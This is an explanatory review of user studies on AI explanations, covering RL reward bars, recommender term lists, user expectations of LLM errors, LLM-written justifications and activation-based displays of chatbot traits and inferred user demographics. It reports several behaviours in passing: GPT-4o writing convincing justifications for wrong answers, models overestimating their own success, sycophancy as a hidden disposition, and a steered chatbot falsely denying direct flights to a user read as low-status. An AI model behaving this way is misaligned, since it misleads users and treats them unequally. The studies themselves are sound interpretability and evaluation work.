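*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) separated the two kinds of explanation more cleanly. The study's agents had learned by trial and error to collect as many points as possible. In one experiment, 127 people judged agents driving on a simulated highway, and in another, 159 people judged agents playing Pacman.

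The researchers gave the agents different priorities. One driver, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. For each pair of goals, participants had to say which mattered more to the agent, or whether it was indifferent between them.

The local explanation was reward decomposition. An agent of this kind estimates the future points it can expect from each possible action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Septon and colleagues trained theirs to make a separate estimate for each goal and add them up:

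Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is an action, c is a goal, and Q is the expected number of points, with later points counting for less. Suppose a driver who accelerates can expect 20 points from speed, 8 from lane changes and 2 from the right-hand lane. The total is 30, so the driver accelerates unless another action has a higher total. Participants saw the three parts as coloured bars. The bars are a sound explanation because the agent chooses by adding up these numbers.

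A program called HIGHLIGHTS produced the global explanation, a summary of the agent's behaviour, by selecting the moments when the agent's choice mattered most. On the highway, these were the moments with the largest gap between the best and worst actions. Groups without this explanation saw the same number of moments, chosen at random.

The bars made people significantly better at identifying priorities in both experiments. The selected moments helped only in Pacman, and only people who had no bars. Overall, people with both explanations did no better than people with the bars alone. Septon and colleagues nevertheless see signs that the combination helps when two priorities are close:

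| What people saw | Correct about the fast driver | Correct that one Pacman agent preferred ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| Selected moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments and bars | 44% | 20% |
| Selected moments and bars | 55% | 31% |

These figures have wide margins of error, and the researchers report no significance tests for them. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Even people with both explanations did no better than guessing on the Pacman agent.

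Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars also suited the test unusually well. Participants had to say which goal mattered most to the agent, and the bars showed how many points it expected from each. In an earlier Pacman experiment that combined similar summaries with saliency maps of the screen, the summaries helped and the maps added little. The local explanation was therefore more useful in Septon's experiment and the global one in the earlier experiment, apparently because the bars and the maps showed different things. The formats also differed, with the maps shown on moving video and the bars beside still pictures.

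People's satisfaction ratings did not reflect how much the bars helped. On the highway, satisfaction was about the same in all groups. In Pacman, people who saw only the selected videos were about as satisfied as those who saw bars, although they did much worse on the test.

A series of local explanations might also add up to general knowledge. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, showed 124 people without AI training 14 decisions by an agent in a simple strategy game. Participants predicted which object the agent's tank would attack, then saw what it did. Depending on their group, they also saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. Both kinds of explanation are local, so the experiment doesn't compare local explanations with global ones.

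At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Of the three groups given explanations, only the group given both kinds wrote significantly better descriptions than the group given none (p = .005). But at three of the 14 decisions, the group with both kinds made the worst predictions and the group with none made the best. At one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who had seen both kinds tried to weigh several factors and predicted the wrong target. No group's predictions improved over the session.

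The bars did reveal an unexpected fault. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned to predict these penalties during training, when it sometimes attacked at random. Only eight people described the fault, and all of them had seen the bars. Knowing about it would help a developer repair the agent, but it would be less useful for predicting attacks, because the trained agent avoided attacking its own side whenever it could.

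*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split among 69 people. Their understanding of a game-playing agent improved with redesigned explanations, but their predictions seem to have got worse.

### Research papers and school grades

Recommender systems such as AuPair are harder to test because their success depends on taste. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 30 computer-science researchers, on a system that recommends research papers. Its local explanation listed two to four terms that had led it to recommend a paper, while its global explanation listed the 80 terms most important to the user's whole feed.

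In the first experiment, participants spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic of their own. They could correct the system by raising or lowering the weight of a term. People with both explanations felt more able to explain how the system should change than people with only the global one (p = .015) or only the local one (p = .030). These ratings were self-reported, and neither difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

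Participants' comments suggest that the two kinds of explanation had different uses. One person saw from the global list that the system favoured a particular author, and reduced that author's weight. Another used a local explanation to find out why a surprising but relevant paper had appeared, to get more like it. Nine people said they forgot or rarely used the local explanations, compared with one for the global list, though the layout may partly explain the difference.

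The second experiment measured performance on feeds the researchers had prepared. One feed was supposed to cover misinformation on social media but had become too focused on the coronavirus, so it ranked relevant papers on other misinformation near the bottom. Participants tried to spot irrelevant recommendations and to predict which of three new papers the system would rank last. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either task. In the first experiment, people with both explanations had felt significantly more able to say how the system should change, but this result did not recur in the second. On the misinformation feed, people with only the global list were faster than people with both explanations. But in a follow-up with time limits, no version was clearly better for finding mistakes.

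In *Are you sure?*, Burkart, Robert and Huber compared four levels of explanation. They asked 80 crowd workers to predict the final grades of five Portuguese pupils, on a scale from 0 to 20, from facts such as study time and absences. After each prediction, participants saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. One group had a linear model and saw its weights. The other three groups had a random forest, either with no explanation, with a LIME explanation for the pupil in question, or with LIME explanations for three representative pupils, which were meant to explain the model as a whole.

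| Model and explanation | Model's average error | Error before advice | Error after advice | Shift towards advice | Usefulness, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, weights shown | 4.64 | 6.48 | 5.12 | 59% | 5.35 |
| Random forest, none | 2.90 | 6.32 | 4.51 | 42% | 5.45 |
| Random forest, local | 2.90 | 6.01 | 3.70 | 56% | 5.55 |
| Random forest, global | 2.90 | 6.12 | 3.93 | 55% | 5.43 |

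People moved further towards the random forest's prediction when they had an explanation. This generally made them more accurate, because the model was much better at the task than they were. They would have done better still by simply copying it, as in the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised.

Burkart and colleagues conclude that participants used local explanations more than global ones, but the figures were 56% and 55%. The global version also consisted of three local explanations, from which participants had to work out the model's general behaviour. The linear model isn't a fair test of a readable model either, because its predictions were less accurate. Participants considered the random forest about as useful without an explanation as with one, even though they used its advice less without one.

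People's preferences may also depend on their expertise. Radensky and colleagues mention a study of data scientists in which novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones. They also describe an experiment with a model that predicted reoffending. People thought global explanations were more useful for understanding the model, but local ones were better for judging its fairness case by case.

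## Language models judged by their answers

Most of the systems in these experiments had one task, and people knew what it was. The moderators knew that their classifier looked for toxic comments, so they only had to find out where it went wrong. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no fixed task. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 graduate students at an American university, 35 of whom were using such models. Of those 35, 32 used them for help with writing, 27 for programming and 18 for personal purposes such as advice.

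A chatbot also gives few clues to its limits, because it accepts almost any question and its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones. The study of social media feeds found that people can predict an algorithm whose behaviour matches one familiar idea. No single idea covers a chatbot that writes essays and code and gives personal advice.

Users also interact with a product built around the model. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that companies add standing instructions, filters, search tools and stores of past conversations. Two products built on the same model can therefore behave quite differently.

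The models also keep changing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after the researchers finished writing their questions in late July. One model that the researchers had used to help choose questions was no longer available when the main tests began, and requests for it went to its successor. Viana and colleagues argue that people never finish adapting to such a tool. A user runs into a failure, adopts a precaution, finds a reason to carry on, and repeats the process at the next failure.

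### From one answer to the next

Since nobody can try a model on everything, users generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures how they do this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

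Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's mind. The researchers therefore trained BERT to find pairs that would, and used more of these as the survey went on. In a final test on 492 pairs, when given one pair that had changed people's expectations and one that hadn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. People's inferences therefore follow patterns. One participant reasoned, "This question is just math, it should know".

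Wrong answers changed people's expectations more often than right ones (46% against 32%, estimated with BERT). A right answer to a simple question about colour had little effect on how people expected the answerer to do in chemistry, but a wrong one made them more likely to change their minds. This is a sensible way to judge a person. In a small follow-up with chemistry and logic questions, people's expectations were more accurate for other people than for language models. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football team and then failed on an almost identical problem.

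### Why a more capable model can disappoint

Vafa and colleagues show that such mistakes can cancel out the advantage of a better model. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who knows the first model can do only arithmetic might ask it 100 arithmetic questions and get 100 right answers. A user who assumes the second is good at math in general might ask it 100 questions of each of the three kinds and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second user is better off only if the benefit of a right answer is greater than the harm of a wrong one.

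To compare real models, the researchers scored people's expectations against the models' answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the person's estimate of the probability that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't, and α is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. Relying on the model makes sense only when b is at least α / (1 + α). That threshold is 50% if errors and successes matter equally, and 99% if an error matters 99 times as much as a success. The researchers rescaled the average scores so that 1 is the maximum.

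| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 90% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2, largest version | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2, smallest version | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of eight models when errors mattered little and the worst when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models. But the gap in the second case, at the 99% threshold, is tiny. The score there depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and from the figures, people appear to have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca slightly more than a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

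The expectations in this comparison are also BERT's estimates, for 500 pairs of questions. They assume that a person has seen one answer from an unnamed model, whereas regular users have seen many answers and know which model they chose. The results are stronger evidence that people can't foresee a model's errors than that GPT-4 was worse than Alpaca for anyone.

### Hard problems and easy mistakes

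These models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions that are easy to explain and need no expertise, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They contrast mistakes on these questions with the models' successes, including the computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that appeared in the same month.

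The test has 136 families of four questions. Within a family, the questions differ in names, order or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

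The measure is strict. If a model gets three questions in a family right every time and the fourth right on five of six tries, the family's score falls from 100% to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those six tries avoid the mistake. If mistakes fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better because their mistakes clustered on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

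A calculus student can usually be trusted to add up a bill, because people learn addition first. Expecting a model that solved a problem people find hard to solve one they find easy assumes that the same things are hard for models, but Kelly and colleagues found almost the reverse. People did worst on maths and symbol questions (76% correct) and best on pictures (84%), while the models scored 98% on maths and symbols and 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was -0.64.

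The test's design may explain part of this. At least one of five models had to get each question wrong. Where models are strong, only fiddly questions meet that requirement, and people may get those wrong too. People and models also answered partly different sets of questions. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions kept in the final test, and the researchers didn't ask them to answer repeatedly. These results therefore show that people and the best models fail in different places, but not that people are more reliable.

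It was unsafe to generalise even from one question to a near copy. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four questions and got the other three right on every try. Different models often failed on the same one. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on one version, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong answers. The error boundary was therefore real, but a user who saw the four questions side by side would have had no reason to expect the models to fail on that one.

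Some broader patterns would be easier to teach. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading pictures, mostly positions, directions and counts, and many were off by only one. In another 8%, the model gave the answer to a familiar riddle even though a key detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. Users could learn to count objects in pictures themselves and to check the model's answers to altered versions of well-known puzzles. Researchers chose these questions because models failed on them, so the percentages aren't error rates for everyday use.

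### Explanations written by the model

Chatbots usually support their answers with details that look like a local explanation. But *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that these details are reasons to believe the answer, which may not be the reasons the model produced it. While preparing their experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o why the right answer to each of 12 questions was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and got a presentable paragraph each time.

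In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether such text helps people judge an answer. They had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimate the probability that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Participants didn't see these numbers.

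One measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' normal explanations scored about 59% to 60%. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers chose many questions the models were unsure about. That choice doesn't explain why people were so much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones.

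In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the certainty of their wording. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest were a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence).

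Changing the wording worked better, as people were less confident when the text began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and their estimates were closer to the truth. The researchers simulated this result from existing data and did not test a chatbot that words its answers this way. Even in the simulation, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

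Current models don't reliably warn users that an answer may be wrong. Kelly and colleagues found expressions of doubt in 39% of the failures they examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. They didn't check how often the models hedged on correct answers, so it is unclear whether hedging is more common when the models are wrong.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from the effect of sources. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A chatbot called Theta got half of them right, using answers the researchers had prepared. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

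| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced overreliance on wrong ones. (People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

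Whether explanations or sources are better depends on how often the chatbot is right. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would get about 75% of questions right with explanations alone and 71% with sources alone. The two would work equally well if the chatbot were right roughly 75% of the time.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were still right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with.

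Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One explanation answered yes to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

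### How much the visible reasoning explains

Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to users. Because this reasoning comes first, it is a more plausible explanation of the answer than a justification added afterwards. Results from Kelly and colleagues suggest that the role of the reasoning depends on the task. They ran models at different levels of reasoning effort and counted the tokens, or pieces of words, in the reasoning.

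| Gemini 4 Carbon | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning, in tokens | 29 | 6,616 |
| Maths and symbol families right every time | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Picture families right every time | 66.8% | 69.9% |

In maths, the reasoning evidently contributes a lot to the answer, since results are far worse with little of it. On pictures it makes hardly any difference, so a page of reasoning about the mugs in a picture is a poor guide to how the model counted them. Some models also need very little reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 94.9% of the time on a single try with an average of 14 tokens, which leaves a user almost nothing to read. Gemini 4 Neon was about as reliable with 787 tokens as with 9,852.

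A model's final answer can also contradict its written steps. Kelly and colleagues identified 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by the smallest models. In 42 of them, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, so a user who checked only the steps would have approved a wrong answer.

Varying the effort shows that the reasoning as a whole affects the result, but none of this settles whether its sentences accurately describe how the model reached its answer. To test a particular step, researchers would have to change it and see whether the answer changed too.

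### Predicting other answers from an explanation

Researchers also judge a language model's explanations by counterfactual simulation, which tests whether a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers in changed cases. SHAPTable's users were not given this test. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) treats the reader's mental model as a function that takes a new question and returns either the answer the reader expects or "can't tell". A good explanation should be general, so that the reader can predict answers to new questions, and precise, so that those predictions match the model's actual answers.

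Suppose a chatbot says that a traveller can't take a 150 ml bottle of shampoo in hand luggage "because containers of liquid over 100 ml are not allowed". From this explanation, the reader can predict the chatbot's answers about 150 ml of sunscreen (no) and 50 ml of perfume (yes), but not about scissors. If the chatbot then allows the sunscreen, the explanation was general but imprecise. It misled the reader about what the chatbot would answer, even though it stated the rule correctly.

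A reader who knows the airport rules could predict most of these answers without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* therefore has a predictor guess twice. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question about the same material, and guesses how the model will answer the new question. It then sees the explanation and guesses again. If 6 of 10 guesses are right without the explanation and 8 are right with it, the explanation gets credit for the two additional correct guesses.

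*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also has two phases, with both people and language models as predictors, and compares several ways of writing the new questions. The wording matters because people will expect the same answer anyway if a new question is too close to the old one, and the explanation won't apply if it is too remote. Language models cost less than human participants, but people and models find different questions hard, so a model's success at this task is weak evidence that people would succeed too.

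Inconsistent answers limit how accurately anyone can predict a chatbot's output, as random swaps did with the social media feeds. If a chatbot allows the sunscreen on four tries out of six, a third of predictions will be wrong even with a perfect explanation.

### What users believe and ask

In Kim's experiment, participants could write a follow-up question for Theta. When Theta answered correctly, 71% did so if it gave only the answer, compared with 28% if it added an explanation. The figures for wrong answers were similar, so participants asked less when they had an explanation, whether or not it deserved their trust. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people worked with ChatGPT and could question it as much as they liked. Encouraging them to challenge it or ask for more detail changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

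Users could also ask a model whether it can do a task before relying on it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models estimate their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. In longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

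Lin cites studies in which users confused generating text with searching for it and misunderstood what a chatbot stores about them. Lin describes six common misconceptions, each starting from something true.

| Belief | What is true | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Models first learn by predicting the next word | It ignores what the finished product can do, especially with tools |
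| It gives the average of the internet | Models learn which continuations are likely | Bland answers are partly a result of settings and instructions |
| It copies its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages | Much of what they write is a new combination |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chatting does not change the model itself | The product may store conversations separately |
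| Its safety training is a removable filter | Some products do add separate filters | The training changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is not evidence of beliefs or desires |

Lin offers these corrections as a tool for researchers, designers and policymakers, but did not test whether learning them changes what users do. The earlier experiments with school pupils suggest that reading about language models changes little, but practice in checking answers may help.

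The corrections also differ in what they help users do. Someone who learns that a product stores conversations has a clear reason to leave out a patient's name. Learning that a chatbot is more than autocomplete gives users a reason to trust it more, but doesn't help them decide which answers to check. Knowing that the chatbot miscounts objects in pictures would help more with that, though the next update may make this knowledge out of date.

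## Chatbots that display their internal state

People were poor at judging a chatbot's answers from its text, whether or not the chatbot explained them. Some researchers have therefore tried to show users part of what happens inside the model. As a language model processes a conversation, it converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. The reply depends on these numbers, which users normally don't see.

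In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested a display that used activations to show how strongly a chatbot leaned towards or away from six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The display covered only the current conversation, much less than a global explanation would, and it wasn't a local explanation because it gave no reasons for particular replies.

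### From activations to a score

To measure empathy, for example, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot gets before a conversation. One prompt in a pair asked for compassion, and the other asked the chatbot to treat the user's feelings as irrelevant.
2. Llama answered 40 questions under each prompt. Another model read the answers, and the researchers discarded those that didn't show the intended trait.
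3. The researchers averaged Llama's activations over the empathetic answers and over the unempathetic ones. They subtracted the unempathetic average from the empathetic one, which gave a direction, v.
4. During a conversation, their program takes the activations a at the end of the user's latest message, just before the reply begins, and calculates a score:

s = (a · v) / |v|²

Here a · v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products, and |v|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v.

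Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (1, 0) for empathetic answers and (−3, −2) for unempathetic ones. Then v, the difference between them, is (4, 2), and |v|² is 16 + 4 = 20. A new activation of (2, 1) scores (8 + 2) / 20 = 0.5. An activation of (1, −2) scores (4 − 4) / 20 = 0 because it has no component along v, the direction that represents empathy.

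The program then rescales positive and negative scores separately, so that each trait runs from −1 to 1. The interface labels anything above zero "empathetic" and anything below zero "unempathetic", but zero isn't necessarily the neutral point. In the example, the average empathetic answer scores 0.2 and the average unempathetic one −0.8, so the midpoint is −0.3. An activation of (−1, 0) scores −0.2, which is closer to the empathetic average, yet the interface would label it "unempathetic".

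Karny and colleagues checked the scores with 100 new system prompts per trait, which asked for the trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores rose steadily with the requested level (R² was at least .90 for every trait). This is good evidence that the directions capture something about the traits, but it doesn't show that zero means neutral. The check also compared the scores with the chatbot's instructions, not with readers' opinions of its replies. In another check, messages written to provoke empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages written to provoke sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06.

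### The experiment

The 246 participants, all in the United States, each had two chatbot sessions, one with a helpful assistant and one with a bold character willing to role-play. In each session, participants read the chatbot's system prompt, rated how strongly they expected it to show the six traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again.

Nobody saw a display in the first session. In the second, 81 people again saw none, and 85 saw a fixed wheel, calculated from the system prompt alone, with a wedge for each trait. The other 80 saw a wheel that updated after every message, with a chart of past scores and an alert for the trait that had changed most.

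*Neural Transparency* (2025), by the same researchers, had introduced the fixed wheel for people who design their own chatbots by writing a system prompt. In an online study comparing the wheel with an ordinary chat interface, participants misjudged how strongly the model's activations expressed 11 of 15 traits.

In the newer experiment, the researchers converted ratings to the same scale as the scores and calculated each person's error:

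error = √[ (1/6) × Σ (rating − score)² ]

The sum runs over the six traits, and squaring gives large misses extra weight. Someone who is off by 0.2 on five traits and by 1.4 on the sixth has an error of 0.6, although the average miss is 0.4. In the first session, errors averaged about 0.6 to 0.7, and people were no closer to the scores after chatting than before.

The main measure compared people's ratings after the chat with the average score over the whole conversation. Effects are in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and negative values mean smaller errors.

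| Ratings compared with scores | Either display against none | Updated display against fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, with the initial score | −0.49 | Same wheel at that point |
| After the chat, with the initial score | −0.34 | Not significant |
| After the chat, with the final score | −0.35 | Not significant |
| After the chat, with the average score | −0.36 (p = .008) | −0.32 (p = .037) |

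An effect of −0.36 is modest. If errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. The display mainly helped people who talked to the role-playing chatbot, and that chatbot's scores also varied more from message to message.

According to the paper's summary, both displays led to an improvement, but much of the effect on the main measure came from the updated display. The two figures in the last row imply that the fixed display reduced errors by only about 0.2 standard deviations compared with no display, which would not be significant in groups of this size (p ≈ .2).

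People without a display became more confident, although their first ten-minute chat had not improved their ratings. On a seven-point scale, their belief that they could predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 (p = .046) and their trust by 0.27 (p = .014). AuPair's listeners who got the short tutorial had also become more confident without measurable learning. People with a display showed no such increase, and Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays tempered overconfidence. The evidence for this is weak because a barely significant rise in one group and none in the others doesn't establish that the groups differ.

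### Agreeing with the display

The researchers measured the error in people's ratings against the same score that the display showed. A smaller error therefore means closer agreement with the display, which indicates a better understanding of the chatbot only if the display is right. When people gave their ratings before the chat, the wheel was beside the rating form and they could copy it. The researchers treat that comparison mainly as a check that people could read the wheel.

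On the main measure, they argue that people can't just have seen the answer, because people had to judge the whole conversation and each wheel showed only one moment. The results give this some support. If people with the updated display had copied the last wheel they saw, their ratings should have been closer to the final score than those of people with the fixed display, but the difference was not significant. However, people can also estimate an average from a gauge, as a passenger who watches the speedometer can fairly estimate a car's average speed without knowing what makes the driver speed up.

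The display may also have taught people how to use the scale. The researchers set the ends of the scale with system prompts written to push each trait to an extreme, so ordinary conversations may score well short of them. People without a display had no way of knowing this. Suppose every trait in a conversation scores either 0.4 or −0.4. Someone who gets all six directions right but always answers 1 or −1 would have an error of 0.6, which is worse than the 0.4 error of someone who knows nothing about the chatbot and always answers 0.

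One participant with the updated display, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting work as an audiobook narrator. P224 found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, but the chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. P224 had looked at the display but preferred to judge from the text, saying "I can read how the AI responded". This was one of the worst performances in the study by the researchers' measure.

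Karny and colleagues think activations can reveal a disposition that the wording hides. That is plausible for sycophancy, since a chatbot may give up accuracy to please the user without any sign of it in the text, but it is less plausible for empathy. If the replies were kind and the advice was good, P224 had little reason to care about the score. The score may also have been wrong, or its zero point misplaced. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it included no independent judgement of the replies.

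Another participant's experience suggests that the scores do track something readers notice. P146 had the fixed display, which showed the assistant as very slightly empathetic, but found the assistant "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy −0.7. The hidden score had dropped to −0.65 when P146 asked about retirement savings, and it stayed low afterwards. P146 had ignored the outdated display and given a rating close to the model's current score. P234 used the same kind of display as a guide and rated the assistant mildly sycophantic after the chat, almost the same rating as before, although the score had been strongly on the honest side for most of the conversation.

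The best argument for the updated display comes from participant P229, who watched to see which questions "made them swing the most". P229 had expected an empathetic assistant, with a rating of 0.4, and ended with −0.4 after nine questions on subjects from politics to retirement savings. The average score was −0.46. Someone who learns which subjects make a chatbot colder is beginning to form a functional mental model. To test whether participants had formed one, the researchers could have hidden the display again, asked them to predict how the chatbot would respond to new messages, and had independent readers judge the replies.

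### TalkTuner's assumptions about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, an interface that shows users what a chatbot's activations indicate about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can check these assumptions for themselves, and can change them to see how the answer changes. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, a model from 2023.

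No suitable collection of real conversations existed, so the researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education or status. They then trained a linear probe for each category, such as "male" or "older adult". A probe is a list of weights, θ, that converts activations x into a probability:

p = σ(x · θ)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. A trait direction in the newer display is the difference between two averages, while a probe's weights come from training on labelled examples. To estimate the user's gender, the program adds the words "I think the gender of this user is" after the latest message and applies the probe to the activations at that point.

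The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on artificial conversations they had not trained on. With 19 real people, the readings of age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time after six turns. But all the participants had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. If the other two were under 65, a display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been correct about 86% of the time. The readings were also less accurate for women (58.6% over all turns) than for men (70.4%).

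A reading of a chatbot's internal state can accurately show what the model has inferred about the user even when that inference is wrong. One man saw that TalkTuner showed him as female, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses for him to wear to a party. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases. A reading like this explains the chatbot's advice better than one that described the user correctly.

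The researchers also tested whether the model uses this information. They added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations while the model wrote its reply, to push it towards treating the user as, say, a woman or a teenager. For each of 30 questions per attribute, they produced two replies with opposite settings and asked GPT-4 to match each reply to its setting. GPT-4 succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute. Some effects were worrying. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but it claimed that there were no direct flights when the user's status was set to low.

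### What users did with the controls

The 19 participants used the chatbot to choose a party outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise programme. Each tried an ordinary chat window, the display alone, and the display with controls. The controls let them fix an attribute, and the chatbot then answered again on that assumption. The attribute stays fixed until the user releases it, so fixing it is a correction, much like editing a word's weight in EluciDebug. However, it changes only what the model assumes about one person.

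The most obvious benefit was that users could correct a wrong assumption without explaining themselves. Five people said they preferred this to writing longer prompts. One of them didn't want to type out the same personal information "over and over again".

The controls also let people run experiments. Nearly half the participants found biased answers, often by checking what the chatbot would tell someone else. A man who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives moved his status setting towards low and got an eight-day trip. Another participant found that lowering the education or status setting made answers much shorter. Three people got more detailed answers with the gender set to male than to female, and a woman who discovered this said it "made me sad". Users could not have seen these patterns in a single reply, because each answer looks reasonable until they see the alternative.

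In these experiments, the controls set an attribute to complete certainty and pushed the activations hard in that direction. The chatbot may behave less stereotypically towards a real person whose messages only hint at a low income. To find out, the researchers would have to compare its replies to such people with its replies under the controls.

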